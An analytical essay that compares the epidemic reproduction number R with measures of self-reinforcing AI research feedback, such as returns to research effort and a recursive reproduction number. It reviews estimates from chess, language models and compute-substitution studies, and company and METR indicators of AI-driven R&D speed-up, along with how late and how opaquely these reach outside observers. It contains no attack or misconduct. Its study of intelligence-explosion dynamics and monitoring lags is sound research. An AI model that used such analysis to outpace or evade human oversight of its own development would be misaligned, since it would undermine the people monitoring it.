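Parag and Donnelly conclude that governments should consider acting on a suspected resurgence before the data confirm it, and accept some false alarms. They cite New Zealand's and Australia's COVID-19 policies as examples. They also argue that better and more varied surveillance data would help more than better models of case counts. They acknowledge that they did not include the costs of acting, which could change the conclusion.

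The threshold F/(F + M) depends only on costs, so poor data alone are no reason to lower it. Slow detection can lower it, though, by raising the cost of a missed rise. If a department misses a rise at an R of 1.2, infections will have grown by a little over half if the department notices it a week later, and almost fourfold if it takes 20 days. The case for acting early is therefore strongest where detection is slow, growth is fast, and the measure is cheap or easy to reverse. Preparing hospital beds may be worthwhile when the probability of growth is too low to justify a lockdown.

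In *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, Beregi and Parag (2025) found in simulations that the same measures, or measures with the same total budget, could have very different results depending on when they were used. They also found that delays in the data did more harm than low ascertainment.

Parag, Lambert and colleagues then used this approach to add the missing costs. Each week, their algorithm projected the epidemic forward and compared the cost of a lockdown with the costs of high infections and overloaded hospitals. For COVID-19, they assumed a mean generation interval of 6.5 days, a mean reporting delay of 10.8 days and an average ascertainment rate of 38%. Relative to perfect data, these reporting problems delayed the start of lockdowns by 2–4 weeks and their end by less than one week. For Ebola, the delays were 4–5 weeks and 1–2 weeks.

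They see this as support for acting early during growth. But the algorithm already accounted for the downsides of waiting, and it still started lockdowns later when the data were poor. The simulations are better evidence for the value of good data than for acting without them. The results also depend on how heavily the algorithm penalizes lockdowns and on the assumption that everyone mixes evenly.

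Finding more infections, or finding them sooner, can bring a health department closer to Parag and Donnelly's limit but not past it, because the limit already assumes that every infection is reported immediately. Getting past it requires a different kind of information, such as separate counts for each group or surveys of people's contacts, since contacts change before infections do. Parag and Donnelly suggest combining case counts with sources such as wastewater and viral loads, but did not test whether this would detect resurgence sooner.

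In the New Mexico example, publishing every day, with no gap between the last day of data and publication, would save the most time, roughly six days of the 20-day delay. Testing people when their symptoms start, instead of at the emergency department, would save about four days, and recording ten times as many visits would save less than four. In a district with only two visits a day, more visits would save the most time, because collecting enough to detect a rise in R to 1.2 would take about 40 days, and ten times as many visits a day would cut that to four.

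## Defining a feedback parameter for AI research

In an epidemic, today's infections cause tomorrow's. AI research now has a similar feedback, because companies use AI systems to develop better ones. Several researchers have asked how strong this feedback must be to sustain itself, and their answers all have a threshold of one.

### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback loop in two steps. AI systems do research work, which adds to the effective number of researchers. This larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to the workforce again. Part of the loop already exists. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In March 2026, they carried out 1% of the company's research and development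 work with only broad human oversight, and by August they carried out 26%.

But ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, data to learn from, and time for training runs, which can last three months or more.

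Older technologies had feedback loops too. For instance, better chips run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over most or all of the research. They focus on software because a company can use an improved AI system almost immediately, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### Returns to research effort

Let A be software quality, for example the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed capability. If A doubles, the same result takes half as much computing. Let E be the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which A rises at the speed

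dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is A^(−β) × E^λ. Doubling research labour, E, multiplies this growth rate by 2^λ. Doubling A while labour stays the same multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), so β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then a constant multiplied by

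A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above one. Eth and Davidson (2025) had earlier posed the question in the same form in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

When labour and software both grow steadily, the ratio r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of labour. With full automation, doubling A also doubles labour, which is enough for r further doublings of A.

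Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of uncertain estimates for three subfields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Doublings of A completed | Length of the latest doubling, months | Time since the start, months | Growth rate relative to the start |
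|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect this, because r must fall below one as AI approaches physical limits.

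The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months. The epidemic R has the same limitation, since how fast an epidemic grows also depends on the generation interval.

The example assumes full automation from the first day and ignores shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes that the workforce grows in proportion to A, which is reasonable if A measures how efficiently an existing AI system runs. But the available estimates of r use training efficiency, and more efficient training makes systems more capable rather than more numerous. If each doubling of training efficiency raised the effective workforce by only 60%, or 0.68 of a doubling, the number to compare with one would be 1.39 × 0.68, or 0.94, and progress would slow down.

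*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models that measure progress with a single number, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Chan and colleagues make a similar point but are optimistic about growth. They argue that if a genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, gains in capability could expand the workforce by more than such models assume.

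### When AI does only part of the research

A high r gives little information about the present, because people still do much of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that also applies to partial automation. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

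Their condition multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to better algorithms. Combining the last two into e, the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1%, gives

return to research × e > 1

With full automation and labour as the only input, e is one and the condition is simply r > 1. If the return is 1.39 but a 1% improvement in software currently adds only 0.4% to research effort, the product is 0.56. It would reach one when e reached 0.72, so acceleration could become self-sustaining before AI did everything. (Cunningham and colleagues count computing power for experiments as part of research effort, whereas Chan and colleagues count only labour, so numbers from the two papers aren't interchangeable.)

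In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product is currently below one but rising. Two of them write in a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable.

A product above one may not stay there. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can help improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper lowers the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would lower the total by only half. Growth would therefore speed up only temporarily unless AI also learned to improve the other step. Progress could also accelerate only in the skills that AI research requires, such as optimising code.

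### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time that an improvement takes to come back as faster research. The model tracks x, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much cheaper AI has made a fixed set of research tasks. Five quantities describe the loop:

- a, the recursive gain, is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in capability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost.
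- χ, the operational closure, is the share of that benefit that survives testing, integration and deployment. It lies between zero and one.
- σ, the hardening rate, is the percentage by which a 1% improvement lowers the productivity of further research because the easier ideas are gone.
- v is the speed at which x is rising.
- τ is the development cycle, the time before an improvement returns as greater research productivity.

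To derive the threshold, imagine that a laboratory makes a small extra gain, ξ, on top of its normal progress. The gain uses up some easy ideas, which slows progress by vσξ. After a delay of τ, it also makes research more productive, which speeds progress up by vχaξ. The rate of change of the gain is therefore

dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vχa × ξ(t−τ)

If χa equals σ, a constant gain exactly sustains itself. If χa is larger, the gain grows, and if it is smaller, the gain fades. Burtsev therefore defines the recursive reproduction number as

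R_AI = χa/σ

Suppose a 1% improvement could raise research productivity by 1.5%, that 80% of this benefit survives, and that the improvement makes further research 1% harder. R_AI is then 0.8 × 1.5/1, or 1.2.

The earlier ratio r is a special case of R_AI. If x is the logarithm of A, AI does all the research, and there is no delay, then χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R_AI = r. R_AI can also describe a laboratory as it is today, including its human staff. A laboratory with many people can have a high χ if they quickly check and adopt what AI produces, while a fully autonomous system has a low χ if its results keep failing tests.

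R_AI also changes as research advances. In one version of the model, σ is inversely proportional to the distance left to the limit of the current research approach. Halfway to that limit, σ has doubled, so R_AI halves unless feedback has become stronger. R halves in the same way when half the population becomes immune. A new AI architecture could move the limit further away and raise R_AI again, as a variant that evades immunity raises R.

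### Why fast progress doesn't settle the question

The speed v multiplies both terms in the equation for a small gain, so it cancels out of R_AI. A laboratory that doubles its staff and computing power may progress twice as fast without changing how much of one improvement carries over into the next. The extra resources resemble imported infections, which can keep case numbers high while local R is below one. A laboratory with few resources can have an R_AI above one and still progress slowly.

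*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. This is evidence of feedback, but it does not show that the feedback parameter exceeds one.

Suppose that AI assistance doubled research productivity over a period in which software became ten times as efficient. On average, each 1% improvement in software then raised productivity by about 0.3%. If each 1% also made further progress 1% harder, R_AI averaged only 0.3. The latest improvements could have contributed much more than the average, but we can't tell from the doubling alone whether they did.

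### How slowly a crossing appears

When R_AI passes one, nothing sudden happens. A small gain eventually grows at the rate u that satisfies

u + vσ = vσ × R_AI × e^(−uτ)

If vσ is 1 per year, the development cycle is half a year and R_AI is 1.2, the solution is u = 0.126 per year, and the gain doubles in about 5.5 years. With no delay, it would double in 3.5 years.

The equation for a small gain is a renewal equation. Today's gain equals R_AI times past gains, weighted by the time they take to return. This interval is the development cycle plus the time the faster research takes to build up new capability, which averages 1/(vσ). In the example, the mean interval is 0.5 + 1, or 1.5 years. By comparison, CDC's mean generation interval for COVID-19 is 2.9 days. With that interval and an R of 1.2, infections double in about 11 days.

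Faster research shortens the wait but not the development cycle, so u can't exceed ln(R_AI)/τ, however high v becomes. The table shows both cases for a half-year cycle.

| R_AI | Years for a small gain to double, vσ = 1 per year | Shortest possible doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 21 | 7.1 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The table describes an extra gain in capability, not capability as a whole. Overall capability rises in every row and would rise even if R_AI were below one. With the middle column's settings, a small gain grows by about 13% a year when R_AI is 1.2 and shrinks by about 13% a year when it is 0.8. Anyone watching overall progress would have to separate this difference from the effects of new computers and new staff.

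The 17-month example leaves out the delay, which matters there too. With the same λ, β and initial pace, a small gain would initially take about a year to double without a delay and about two years with a half-year delay.

### Several laboratories together

Laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Burtsev therefore extends R_AI to a table, K. Each entry is the gain that one laboratory receives from another, or from itself, divided by the receiving laboratory's hardening rate.

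Suppose two laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.7 on their own, and each gain at one also produces a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. Laboratory A now makes an improvement worth 10 units.

| Round | Gain at A | Gain at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 13.3 |

Each laboratory would have a feedback parameter below one if it worked alone, but the total grows by 10% a round. An assessment of a single company could therefore miss feedback that passes through its competitors. In general, the number to compare with one is the largest eigenvalue of K, here 1.1, which is the factor by which the total eventually grows each round. Epidemiologists use the same calculation when a disease spreads between towns or age groups.

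Burtsev compares closed laboratories with an open research community, using invented parameters. The open community puts in 20% less effort and each member's feedback parameter is below one, but it moves from human-level AI to far more capable AI in 2.8 years, while the closed laboratories take 6.1 years. Because the parameters are invented, the comparison shows only that sharing can more than make up for lower effort.

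Feedback can also pass between fields. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how improvements in one research sector help others and how economic growth pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

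### Generation time and infinite growth

Such infinities depend on how a model treats time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the generation time, the time taken to go once around the feedback loop, is decisive. Ord borrows the term from the study of population growth, the spread of disease and nuclear chain reactions.

Growth is singular if A becomes infinite at a finite date. With r above one, the equation for dA/dt always gives this result because it lets every tiny improvement feed back immediately. In reality, each trip around the loop takes time. If each trip takes at least a week, at most 52 can happen in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains.

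Singular growth therefore requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI designs faster computers and then runs on them. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The improvement per generation matters much less and can even shrink, as long as the improvements add up to infinity.

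Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a training run can take three months. Companies can improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, but it is unclear how far this can go. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that progress might first accelerate as automation shortens the loop, then settle into fast exponential growth once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

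Growth that stays finite can still be dangerous, because a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r cross one when λ equals β, and in the example above both happen to be about 1.39. With λ = 2.8 and β = 2, however, λ/β is 1.4 and Ord's r is 1.8.

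### Comparison with the epidemic R

| | What reproduces | Over what interval | What a value of one means | Present or hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic R | Infections | Generation interval, usually days or weeks | Daily infections hold steady | Present conditions |
| r = λ/β | Doublings of software quality | None in the model | Software improves at a constant percentage rate | Full automation |
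| R_AI | A small gain in research capability | Development cycle plus the time to build up new capability | The gain neither grows nor fades | Present conditions |
| Cunningham and colleagues' product | A percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency | None in the basic model | Efficiency improves at a constant percentage rate without extra people or computing power | Present AI contribution |

R_AI is the closest counterpart, because it describes current conditions and comes with an interval. The value of r is more like R0, because neither describes the present situation. R0 applies to a population without immunity, and r applies to research without people. But epidemiologists can observe the start of an outbreak, which R0 describes, while nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

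An epidemic with R at 0.9 eventually dies out unless new cases keep arriving, whereas AI research with R_AI at 0.9 keeps advancing, and does so faster than it would without feedback. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R_AI stays below one throughout, yet feedback brings human-level AI forward by 2.7 years, from 24 years away to just over 21. It brings the later, more advanced milestone forward by about 22 years.

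## What existing estimates of AI research returns rest on

Estimates of r come from research that people did. Analysts measure how fast a field's software improved and compare this with how fast its research workforce grew.

### Software growth against labour growth

r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of labour, so it equals the doubling time of labour divided by the doubling time of software. If labour doubles every 12 months and software every 8 months, r is 12/8, or 1.5.

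Eth and Davidson collected measurements of software progress in several fields. The last column of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that research labour doubled every 12 months in every field.

| Field | What became more efficient | Doubling time, months | Illustrative r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Training | 16 | 0.75 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training | 8 (95% interval 5–14) | 1.5 (0.9–2.4) |
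| Language models since November 2021 | Cost of running | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Translation, two analyses | Training | 4 and 6 | 3.0 and 2.0 |
| The board game Go | Training | 4 | 3.0 |
| Atari video games | Use of data | 10–18 | 0.7–1.2 |

With the same labour growth, r is above one for some fields and measures and below one for others. The fastest rates are the least reliable, because the figures for translation and Go come from rougher analyses of shorter periods, and the cost of running language models fell partly because hardware became cheaper and companies cut their profit margins.

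Labour is even harder to measure. No one has a count of everyone who contributed to a field, so most estimates rely on publication records.

### From chess to language models

Computer chess is the field with the best data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* used the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play. The researchers converted these gains into equivalent computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

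For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of software progress and a count of the authors publishing relevant work. Each estimate was a broad prior updated with a single data point, so the researchers couldn't test whether their equation fitted the field. The median r was above one in all four fields, but not significantly in any of them, and the researchers put more weight on chess. For the whole US economy, their median estimate of r was only 0.25.

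Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again using publication records to measure labour. Chan and colleagues report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for these fields, and use averages of the results in their 17-month example. The 90% intervals are 0.73–2.09 for computer vision, 0.38–2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07–3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models excludes values below one.

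Ho and Whitfill also tried calculating r for OpenAI. From late 2022, the company's computing budget doubled about 1.9 times a year and its staff about 1.2 times, while the training efficiency of language models doubled about 1.6 times. They weighted computing at two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending. With that weighting, research inputs doubled about 1.7 times a year, so r is 1.6/1.7, or roughly 0.95.

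This ratio counts computing as part of research effort. If the supply of computing stopped growing and only automated labour increased, the 0.95 would fall to about 0.3, because labour has a one-third weight. The same correction would lower the central values from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. The right size for the correction depends on how easily labour can replace computing.

### A range built from judgements

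Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it step by step to describe fully automated AI research with fixed computing power.

| Step | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency against number of researchers in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
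| Fine-tuning and other improvements after training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, for which new algorithms are easier to find | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

They then set the bounds at a third of the median and three times the median, which gives 0.4 to 3.6. They treated equal ratios within this range as equally likely, which gives a 58% probability that r is above one. The width of the range is a judgement, unlike the intervals that Ho and Whitfill calculated from data.

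The final r depends heavily on the doubling for capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and Forethought chose 2. The final r would be 0.6 with no adjustment for capability, 1.0 with a factor of 1.7, and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

The factor of 9/16 comes from two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months. OpenAI's method compared systems at a fixed level of performance, so it left out algorithms that help only on larger computers.

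### Which way the faults push r

Growth in computing probably makes estimates of r too high. Companies used more and more computing over the period the data cover, and some software advances depended on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains with a lot of computing and relatively small ones with little. An estimate that credits such gains to researchers alone overstates what they could achieve with a fixed supply of computing. Davidson and Houlden's two adjustments for this lower r from 4 to 1.7.

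Publication records can bias estimates of r in either direction. Language models use residual connections, a technique from computer vision, but a count limited to language research leaves out the people who developed it. Suppose software doubles every 9 months and the number of counted researchers doubles every 12 months, giving an estimated r of 1.33. If the full workforce doubled only every 18 months, the true r would be 2. Ho and Whitfill think this kind of error is plausible, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than AI companies. But companies employ many people who never publish. If their number grew faster than the number of authors, the estimate of r would be too high.

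Using training efficiency introduces an error of unknown direction, because the feedback loop depends on how much research the resulting systems can do. In an earlier example, a doubling of training efficiency added 0.68 of a doubling to the effective workforce, whereas Davidson and Houlden assume it adds two. With a measured value of 1.4, the first assumption gives an r of 0.95 and the second gives 2.8.

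Estimates of r are too low if they leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, and software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such improvement often helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, at least in particular domains, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase.

All these estimates also describe the past. The language-model series averages progress from 2012 to 2023, so it can't show whether r has changed since then. The underlying equation comes from studies of economies and industries that grew a few per cent a year. Nobody knows whether it still holds when the research workforce grows a hundredfold in a year or two.

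### Is computing the bottleneck?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing with labour. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above one, the two inputs are substitutes and additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing by designing better experiments, but if it is below one, the inputs are complements and additional researchers soon have too little computing to test their ideas.

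The condition for explosive growth changes with the elasticity:

- Above one, it is the familiar r > 1.
- At exactly one, it is r multiplied by labour's share of research effort > 1. This is the case behind the reduction to a third.
- Below one, growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

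One study uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its first model, which counts all the computing that researchers use, gave an elasticity of substitution between computing and labour of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This suggests that the two are strong substitutes.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest training run, so each experiment takes more computing as companies train larger models. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that additional researchers achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

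The opposite results arise because computing became much cheaper relative to wages while large experiments became more expensive. The data don't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run the same every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

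The first estimate is also less solid than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduced it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of computing differently reduced it to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe this last estimate as similar to the others, but it is below one, the value that separates substitutes from complements.

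### Measures of AI capability

The data behind r are old and indirect, so analysts have turned to newer indicators of how fast AI is improving and how much of AI research is done by AI. None of these indicators measures r, but they track current conditions more closely.

METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes human experts. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The measure is now near its limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. It is also unclear how to convert hours into research ability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows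 what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite one would.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The accelerations could therefore reflect a new training method rather than AI's contribution to research.

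Estimates of a recent acceleration depend heavily on when the analyst assumes it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own calculations with a version of the index. If the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, progress became 1.86 times as fast. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.6, progress became 4.28 times as fast, but that figure depends largely on the jump to Mythos Preview two months later.

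### Reports from inside the companies

Anthropic's figures for AI-written code (over 80%) and for work done with only broad human oversight (26%) measure how much AI does, but not how much faster research has become. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

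Kwa also points out that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because besides coding, researchers have to run large experiments and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Before June, AI agents had worked fewer hours than people. Experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, although available computing had grown too. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

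Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey at Anthropic and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity.

Even an accurate answer about productivity would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that the pace of overall AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's own statement implied that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast to double it. If the pace of progress follows a constant power law in staff speed, staff working four times as fast would multiply it by 1.8 on Redwood's estimate and 1.3 on Anthropic's.

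### METR's speed-up estimate

The twofold speed-up mentioned earlier comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside assessment. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees.

The twofold figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with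 clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is even less certain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined it with the twofold figure and concluded that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Replacing the twofold figure with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would give about 1.2 to 2.4. The 1.7 estimate uses the same data as METR's result, so it does not independently confirm that result. Yet it led all the forecasters involved to expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI will be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027.

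Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This observation favors a high r, but it comes from one company over about a year, during which computing power was also growing.

### How late the indicators arrive, and who can see them

| Indicator | What it describes | When the public learned of it | Who can see the evidence |
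|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | One model's ability | Once METR had tested the model | METR, which publishes the results |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | A change in April 2024 | At least 19 months later | Anyone |
| AI-written code at Anthropic | May 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Work with only broad oversight at Anthropic | August 2026 | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Agent use at OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | 6 September 2026 | OpenAI |
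| METR's speed-up estimate | October 2025 to October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Anthropic, and METR during its visit |
| Lifland and colleagues' estimate | The same period | 10 November 2026 | The same, since it uses METR's figures |

The companies' own figures reach the public within weeks, but outsiders can't check them. Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Public benchmark scores are easy to check, but a lasting change in their trend can take more than a year to establish. They also don't cover models that a company uses internally but has not yet released.

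One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, the company wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

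Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. In its stock-market filing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date.

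## Applying the epidemic methods to AI progress data

An analyst outside the AI companies has benchmark scores, release dates and whatever else the companies publish. Estimating research feedback from these data the way epidemiologists estimate R would require much the same steps.

| Epidemic step | Counterpart in AI | Does the method carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the generation interval | Measuring the development cycle | Only with companies' internal records |
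| Completing late counts | Allowing for unreleased models and unpublished methods | Hardly, because past releases are few and delays change |
| Correcting for changes in testing | Linking old benchmarks to new ones | Yes, if enough models take both |
| Separating imported cases | Separating growth in computing and staff | No, except through experiments |
| Calculating the uncertainty in R from counts | Calculating uncertainty from capability scores | No |
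| Comparing first estimates with settled ones | The same | Yes |

The check in the last row requires only an archive. Anyone who estimates a speed-up today can repeat the calculation in a year with the same method. A stable estimate could still be wrong, just as a stable estimate of R could be.

### The development cycle

Contact tracers learn about generation intervals by asking patients where they caught a disease. For AI research, Burtsev had to assume the length of the development cycle, using half a year in most scenarios, 0.3 years for closed laboratories and one year for competing blocs of countries. A single figure is also too simple, because a better coding agent can speed up research on the day a company installs it, while a new architecture helps only after the next training run. The cycle needs a distribution, like w, but outsiders have little data from which to estimate one.

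An analyst with a company's records could follow individual improvements from the first successful test to their use in a later model. The correction for right truncation would then apply, because an improvement made last month can have sped up research by now only if its cycle was short.

In a steadily growing or shrinking epidemic, a wrong generation interval can't put the estimate of R on the wrong side of one, because infections are visibly rising or falling. Likewise, in Burtsev's model, cycle length doesn't affect whether a small extra gain grows or fades. But analysts observe only overall capability, which rises whether that gain grows or fades.

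The cycle may also be getting shorter, which can look like stronger feedback. Suppose that improvements take six months to speed up research, and that a company shortens this delay to three months over a three-month period. At the start of the period, its researchers benefit from the capability the company had six months earlier, and at the end they benefit from the capability it had when the period began. They receive six months' worth of gains in three months, so the feedback seems twice as strong until the cycle stops shortening, although R_AI hasn't changed.

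### Unreleased models

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of company researchers, forecasters and policy experts, states that AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A reporting triangle could in principle correct for this delay. Each row would be the month in which companies first used a group of models internally, and each column would be the number of months from then until release.

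There are too few releases for this to work well. Suppose a company has released ten comparable models, three of them within two months of first using them. The estimated share released within two months is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. The delays also depend on business decisions. Toner and colleagues point out that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research gives it a competitive advantage. Past delays would then be as misleading as normal reporting delays are during a holiday.

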